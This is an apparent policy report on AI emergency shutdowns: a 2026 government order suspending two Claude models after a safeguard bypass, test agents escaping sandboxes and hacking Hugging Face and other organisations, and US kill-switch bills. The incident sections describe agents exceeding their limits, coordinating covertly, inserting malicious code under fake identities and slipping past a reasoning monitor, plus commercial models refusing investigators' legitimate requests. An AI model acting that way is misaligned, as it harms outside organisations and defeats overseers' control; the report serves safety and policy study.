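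## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

OpenAI chose to withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, but in June 2026 the US government forced a similar decision on Anthropic. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department restricted who could use them, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. This was an unplanned test of whether a developer can withdraw a model when a government demands it.

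Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic launched both on 9 June and offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and pass requests that touch on hacking or certain other dangerous subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

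### The timeline and how much notice Anthropic had

The times below are in US Eastern time and come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have found a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
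| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

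The 90-minute deadline applied to a demand made by telephone, and it passed at 2:30 pm with both models still online. The letter containing the binding order arrived almost three hours later and took effect immediately. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic therefore had no notice of the order, although it had known since lunchtime that the government wanted the models taken offline.

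Officials say Anthropic had more warning. One told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, because Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. But that dispute concerned one customer of a restricted model, so it gave Anthropic little reason to rehearse withdrawing a public one.

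The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both sources spoke anonymously and had an interest in which account was believed.

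### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans too

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The restriction therefore covered a French engineer working in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

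To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality, so blocking internet addresses outside the country would not have been enough. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Every mistake carried penalties, so it disabled both models for everyone.

A narrower shutdown would have taken a lot of preparation. Individual users would have had to prove their citizenship, and business customers would have had to certify which of their staff could use the models. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 would also have had to check their own customers, because Anthropic cannot see who they are. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Anthropic's models, would have needed matching checks. Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality. Such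 checks would help with another order of this kind but would do little in most emergencies, since a dangerous user can be of any nationality.

For Mythos 5, an allowlist of organisations was an easier solution. The Commerce Department's second letter, on 26 June, exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then needed to know only which organisation an account belonged to, and it already had that information on 12 June because Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. An allowlist in the first letter could have spared at least some of those partners a two-week interruption.

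Restricting what Fable 5 could do might have worked, though an allowlist would not have, because the model was public. Anthropic was already sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 as a precaution. Since the concern was about cybersecurity, it could perhaps have done the same for a much wider range of software requests while it investigated. Most other users would have kept a working model. Officials might reasonably have refused, since this would have depended on the kind of safeguard that Amazon had just found a way around.

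### The legal basis

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department regularly sends such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. Anthropic's letter was far broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

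According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that fear, but knew of no precedent for using such a risk to justify a worldwide restriction.

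It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the customer never receives the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

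Anthropic obeyed the letter anyway. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. In a real emergency, a developer that doubted an order's legality might leave the model running while it went to court. A clearer legal power to issue such orders would make that less likely, whether or not this order was justified.

### How the warning reached the government

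Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models. Its researchers found the way round Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the release and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

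The detection was fast and came from outside the developer, whereas officials in the FlowGPT exercise had to rely on the developer's own assessment. But the route was partly a matter of luck. The Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already worked with Anthropic on testing models before release. A routine report to CAISI might have produced a technical judgment before the politicians had to decide.

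*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the government's account, given by White House adviser David Sacks. Sacks said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a hole in the safeguards. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model, so the government reluctantly imposed controls. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A writer in Lawfare also thought the company had dismissed the government's concerns.

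Anthropic had itself given officials reason to respond urgently to a report that someone had got past its safeguards. It had said that models this capable were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Its launch announcement also disclosed that in a brief test, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's dangerous abilities.

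Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different condition for ending it. If the problem was the hole in the safeguards, Anthropic could repair it. But one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could not do. The letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported suspicions that a group linked to China had already used Mythos, although Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company. No technical repair could resolve a senior official's complaint about Anthropic's "recklessness", reported by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

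### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic objected first to the evidence. On the night of the order, it said that officials had described the problem only verbally and that the letter had given no specifics. It had reviewed a report that it believed was Amazon's and found only minor results that other public models could match. It reported that in later tests, several less capable models found the same software weaknesses. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

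Anthropic ran these tests itself and had just filed to sell shares to the public, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than the report justified, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Many security companies want access to such models, so they had something to gain, but they were also well placed to judge the finding.

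The comparison with other models is good evidence that this finding did little harm, but weaker evidence about what somebody else might achieve by building on it. Officials had to decide before anyone knew how much harm the finding could do, much like the participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation who received an ambiguous warning about an AI lab. Still, the comparison was quick to make, since Anthropic had a first version by the evening of 12 June. A temporary restriction on cybersecurity requests would have given CAISI a few days to repeat the comparison.

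Anthropic's second complaint was that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt to get past its safeguards, so the same standard would stop all new frontier models. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were less dangerous than Mythos. That explains why the government singled out Anthropic, but not why a shutdown was needed over a flaw that unlocked only what those other models could already do.

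Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so under a law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Just Security similarly urged the Commerce Department to publish what the threat was, what steps would remove it and whether other models were likely to face the same treatment.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, were more worried about what the episode would teach companies. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, they argue that when officials act on whatever dangers they happen to hear about, developers that conceal problems escape attention. An executive whose next model showed dangerous biological abilities might hesitate to tell the government. Such hesitation could lengthen detection time in a later crisis by far more than the order shortened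 execution time in this one.

### The users and allies who lost access

Customers had no more warning than Anthropic did. The company apologised for the disruption and kept its other models running, so customers could return to Opus 4.8. Switching back was fairly easy, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

Project Glasswing's members used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, and the order took that tool away. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* says that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to check critical systems. It contrasts this with a presidential memorandum, issued a week earlier, that sought to prevent any vendor from switching off AI that US forces depend on.

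The partial return did not help most of these allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that controls still applied to every organisation the administration had not approved. Anthropic said the first group to regain access were US organisations, and on 30 June it was still negotiating access for international partners.

French and British politicians reacted strongly, though not on behalf of their governments. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and pointed out that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of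 building its own AI capacity.

These reactions matter for future containment as well as trade. A government that fears losing an American model overnight may choose an open-weight model it can run itself. That protects it from orders like this one, but no developer could withdraw the open model if it turned out to be dangerous.

### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on 15 June. Working with the government, Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also causes Fable 5 to divert more harmless programming requests to the older model. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

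The repair was probably necessary for Fable 5's return, but the government also asked for commitments that had little to do with the flaw. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, in exchange for the end of the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work on standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious use it found. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

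None of these commitments sets a threshold for restoring a withdrawn model, though most are sensible and several could shorten detection time. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer would find it hard to test itself against that standard. After the partial return, Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the licence terms and the list of approved organisations.

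Anthropic's proposal for next time is a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would have four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
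- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain the method.

Such a scale might have narrowed the argument in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion, and officials could have asked CAISI to check that one point. But the companies drafting the scale all develop or sell the models it would be used to rate, so a government would want its own evaluators to do the scoring. The scale also covers only failed safeguards, so it would not help officials decide what to do about a model that misbehaved unprompted.

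### A fast shutdown under favourable conditions

Anthropic carried out the order in under five hours, while OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. The rollback took longer partly because OpenAI was replacing a model and trying to keep its service stable, whereas Anthropic only had to close access. Still, Anthropic's response is evidence that a large developer can suspend a public model in an evening.

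The episode also confirms that little of the exposure time depends on how quickly a shutdown is carried out. If Fable 5 was dangerous from its release, and the release happened at noon on 9 June, about 82 hours passed before users lost access. The shutdown took about 6 per cent of that time, and Amazon's discovery and the government's deliberations took the rest.

Verification is the least documented task. Users noticed that Fable 5 had gone, but Anthropic did not describe how it checked every other route to the models. These included the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Anthropic later had to reconnect separately. The order restricted access by foreigners, so Anthropic could legally have kept running the models for its American staff. Shutting down a model that was acting against its operators would have required more than restricting who could use it.

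The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models and chose to comply with a decision it thought was wrong. If the models had been open-weight, the order could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Mythos an easy case partly because software companies could use a private version to fix weaknesses, and might have needed only a few weeks' delay to do so. Defences against a biological threat can take much longer to build.

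## The summer 2026 incidents in which test models attacked outside systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI models had attacked outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Because the models were not serving customers at the time, the incidents show how detection and notification work, but not how a developer withdraws a public service. OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products, so it could stop its models without cutting off any customers.

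### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards turned off. AI agents based on two of the models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with its safeguards on. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

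The agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a message board they had improvised. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board.

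The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet |
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and contains it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has informed law enforcement |
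| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about agents in its own systems, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and conclude that OpenAI's models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI, the developer, did and four days before OpenAI knew it was involved. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two security teams made contact.

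Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's, so Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders. A developer that restricts a model's cybersecurity abilities in an emergency could similarly obstruct investigators, unless it has already exempted them.

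OpenAI's alert on 19 July led its staff to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck, because the alert concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems that was not part of that attack. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. Investigators might eventually have used that name to trace the attack to OpenAI anyway, but they had not done so by 17 July, when OpenAI made its customer enquiry.

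### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. On-call staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue.

The agents then overloaded an internal service, which failed on 4 July. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter controls. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within a day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance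 of the agents' communication.

This was mainly a failure to decide, since OpenAI's monitoring had worked and the duty staff had investigated the alert on the day it arrived. Under the incident plan that the company had described in May, an agent's attempt to leave its test environment was apparently not a reason to stop the test. Pausing the tests on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack, which began two weeks later.

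OpenAI did not disclose these warnings in its first statement. On 24 July, the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. OpenAI had taken three days to publish a full account of its GPT-4o rollback, although that problem was much simpler to investigate.

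Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the early warnings or any of OpenAI's response. OpenAI's own account of both is fairly credible where it admits mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell what it left out.

### Stopping the research model

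OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, about 199 hours after the first break-in at Hugging Face. Staff began to stop the tests less than six hours later. By then, the agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines, about four hours after the alert.

Shutting down the research model took much longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving its family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another version that it had since found still running. This was ten days after the alert, although the model had no customers and few internal users.

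Anthropic had closed public access to Fable 5 in under five hours, but it did not need to find and stop every running copy. OpenAI's experience suggests that doing so can take longer, and that a report of a complete shutdown may be wrong. A developer needs a list of its models' versions before it can check that none is still running.

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to such alerts. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and building a tool to halt every test of a given type across the company. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting dangerous activity, after which the 30-minute limit described earlier applies to the most severe alerts. If both limits had applied on 19 July, OpenAI would have paused the tests about three hours before the agents took control of the machine.

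The company also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than catching an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI has also isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access, so that it relies less on noticing a problem in time.

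Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests, but found it sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the activity ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' cybersecurity filters were off. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

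In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, before they knew which runs were responsible, they had ended all the test runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had faced a less obvious sign of trouble and had waited.

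Notification took longer than containment. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI told the company on 3 August, six days after the alert. AISI published its findings the next day. AISI had already contacted GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. The delay mattered less because the tests had stopped, but a developer whose customers use the same model might need the warning immediately. OpenAI said it would set up clearer notification and escalation processes with outside testers.

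AISI now requires staff to justify any internet access in these tests, where it had been the default. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, because its general security monitoring took three days to detect the problem. It also plans to check that each task has a legitimate solution, because agents given a task that seems impossible may look for a solution outside the test.

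### What Anthropic and Meta found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar incidents on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. On the first day, staff stopped all cybersecurity tests after seeing signs that Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three cases in which models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environment, had left it connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told it was a simulation with no internet access.

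Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions and might never have known about them without the search. Mythos 5 had published one malicious package to a software library, which removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it, and Anthropic did not yet know that its model was responsible.

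The first search also missed an intrusion from January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no further incidents as severe.

Anthropic also revised its July explanation that the models attacked real systems largely because they believed they were in a simulation. Its later assessment found that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued unless the evidence was unambiguous.

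Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor classified the activity as causing no real harm because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI's response to its own incident relies heavily on monitors that examine models' reasoning as well as their actions.

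Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these monitors and a set of rules for outside testers. By default, testers should run cybersecurity tests without internet access and verify this before each test. They should tell the model exactly what it may attack, watch its actions as they happen and end any run that goes beyond those limits. Anthropic resumed outside testing once these rules were in place.

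Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service during a test by Irregular. The Information had already reported the incident, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying the cause was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. Meta said it was investigating, but it does not appear to have published a timeline or an account of what it changed. In a letter to Meta two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's ability to detect such behaviour and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

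### How the response compared with the exercises

Attribution took about as long as in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, where it took a week. Hugging Face recognised almost at once that the attacker was an AI agent system, but identifying whose it was took nine days from the break-in and up to a week from the break-in's discovery. The two companies could then confirm the source within a day because both had detailed records and were willing to compare them, whereas a criminal running an open-weight model privately would be unlikely to contact the victim.

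The delay did less damage than it would have in RAND's scenario. Hugging Face could close weaknesses, replace credentials and rebuild machines without knowing who the attacker was. These were no-regret measures, unlike the military and diplomatic responses RAND's players considered. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents remained active inside OpenAI until OpenAI noticed them.

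It is unclear whether any government body coordinated the response. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but named no agency. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, outside researchers and affected companies, but no government agency. Officials may have been involved privately. AISI is part of the British government, but in its own incident it was running the tests, and it contacted GitHub and the developers much as a company would have. The bill before Congress would give government a more formal role by granting CISA shutdown powers over AI.

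Much of the notification appears to have depended on companies volunteering information. OpenAI called Hugging Face and warned the owners of other services its agents had used. OpenAI's public statement led Anthropic to search its own records and alert Irregular. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have searched when it did, and the victims of Anthropic's models would have waited longer for a warning.

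CISA's exercises had aimed to teach companies and agencies whom to call, which would have helped with some of these steps. But an agent can attack an organisation that was never invited to an exercise. On 30 July, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations its models had attacked, and a contact list of AI companies would not have solved that problem.

Anthropic told organisations that had noticed nothing, which is evidence against the worry that developers will hide such incidents. Telling them was probably easier because OpenAI had gone first and attracted most of the attention. METR wants companies to track these incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For now, investigators depend on the terms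 a developer offers. OpenAI limited METR to one week of events, while Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation that can be extended and cover events beyond the dates of the incidents.

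## What laws and bills require of emergency shutdown

In the summer 2026 incidents, companies largely decided for themselves when to stop a model and whom to warn. A law could settle this in advance by specifying whether a developer must be able to shut its model down, whether a government may order it to, and whether anyone must show beforehand that the shutdown works. Two bills in the US House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deal with emergency shutdowns. The table compares them with rules elsewhere as of December 2026.

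| Law or bill | Status | Developer must be able to shut down | Government may order it | Proof required beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Yes | Yes, after an incident | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not passed | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | No | No |
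| EU AI Act | In force | Only by implication | Yes | No |
| China's emergency and cybersecurity rules | In force | Only by implication | Yes, under broad powers | Only cyber drills for critical infrastructure |
| United Kingdom | No law on frontier models | No | No specific power | No |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, power over the largest AI systems.

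A system falls under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company that operates such a system and offers it to others has duties if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. These duties could therefore apply to resellers such as Amazon as well as to developers. A company that publishes a model's weights without hosting the model appears not to be covered.

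The revenue test could also leave out new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the bill is read literally, it could not have applied to Fable 5 before January 2027, although a developer knows least about a model in its first months. DHS might avoid this by treating all versions of Claude as one system. DHS would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

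The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the rules, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, including throttling, disabling a capability, and moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, but it could leave them out. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu nonetheless describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement.

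DHS could issue an emergency order once it had consulted the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
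- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

DHS could not act on a danger until it had produced one of these events. DHS would therefore probably have had no grounds to intervene in the case that led to the Commerce Department's June export-control order, although Lieu's office calls that order an awkward use of export law and presents the bill as a better answer to the same problem. When Commerce issued the order, Amazon's researchers had shown only that they could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and the model had not acted against its operator.

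An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, system data, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. Verification could catch a mistake like OpenAI's in July, when a version of the research model was still running after staff had reported stopping all work on it.

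The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A company at the bill's revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its model, far less than the larger penalty. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day, so it could leave the model on and still take in more than the maximum penalty.

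The introduced text does not require companies to test a shutdown before an emergency. DHS does not have to verify compliance until a company confirms that it has carried out an order. The department could use its power to demand documents and testimony earlier, and it could recommend drills in the voluntary standards that the bill requires it to publish. But a company's own engineers could conclude that its shutdown switch works without ever having used it.

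Another clause weakens the incentive to test. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a developer received an order and then found that its switch did not reach the copies on a reseller's machines, it could argue that it had 30 days to fix the fault without penalty, however long the fault had existed.

### The July attack under the bill's definition

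A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion makes sense, because evaluators try to make models resist shutdown or hide their abilities, and a company would otherwise have to report its successful tests as incidents. But the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

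DHS could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the open internet is not one. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could answer that the test was still running.

Even without the exclusion, the bill would have given OpenAI no duties for the research model that did most of the damage, because that model had no customers and no revenue. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it might have failed the revenue test because it was new.

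The reporting deadline would have made little difference even if the bill had applied. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, so it would have had until 4 August to report, but it told the public on 21 July. An emergency order followed by an inspection might have helped more, by finding the last version of the research model sooner.

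Congress could narrow the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment and extend the duties to models a company uses only internally. Deliberate tests would remain exempt, but the duties would apply to an attack on an outside organisation wherever it started.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. Obernolte's bill had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage,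 in a single incident.

The secretary could act before the harm occurred. The bill covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue, so it would cover a new model immediately. Orders could also restrict a developer's internal use of a model. But the harm threshold applies to a single incident, so a series of smaller ones, such as the 400 FlowGPT attacks in the earlier illustration, would not meet it.

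An emergency order could go through four stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at most.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
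3. **Final order.** The secretary sets out the facts and reasons in writing. The order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. **Rescission.** Every order states the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. A developer that applies for this gets an answer within 14 days.

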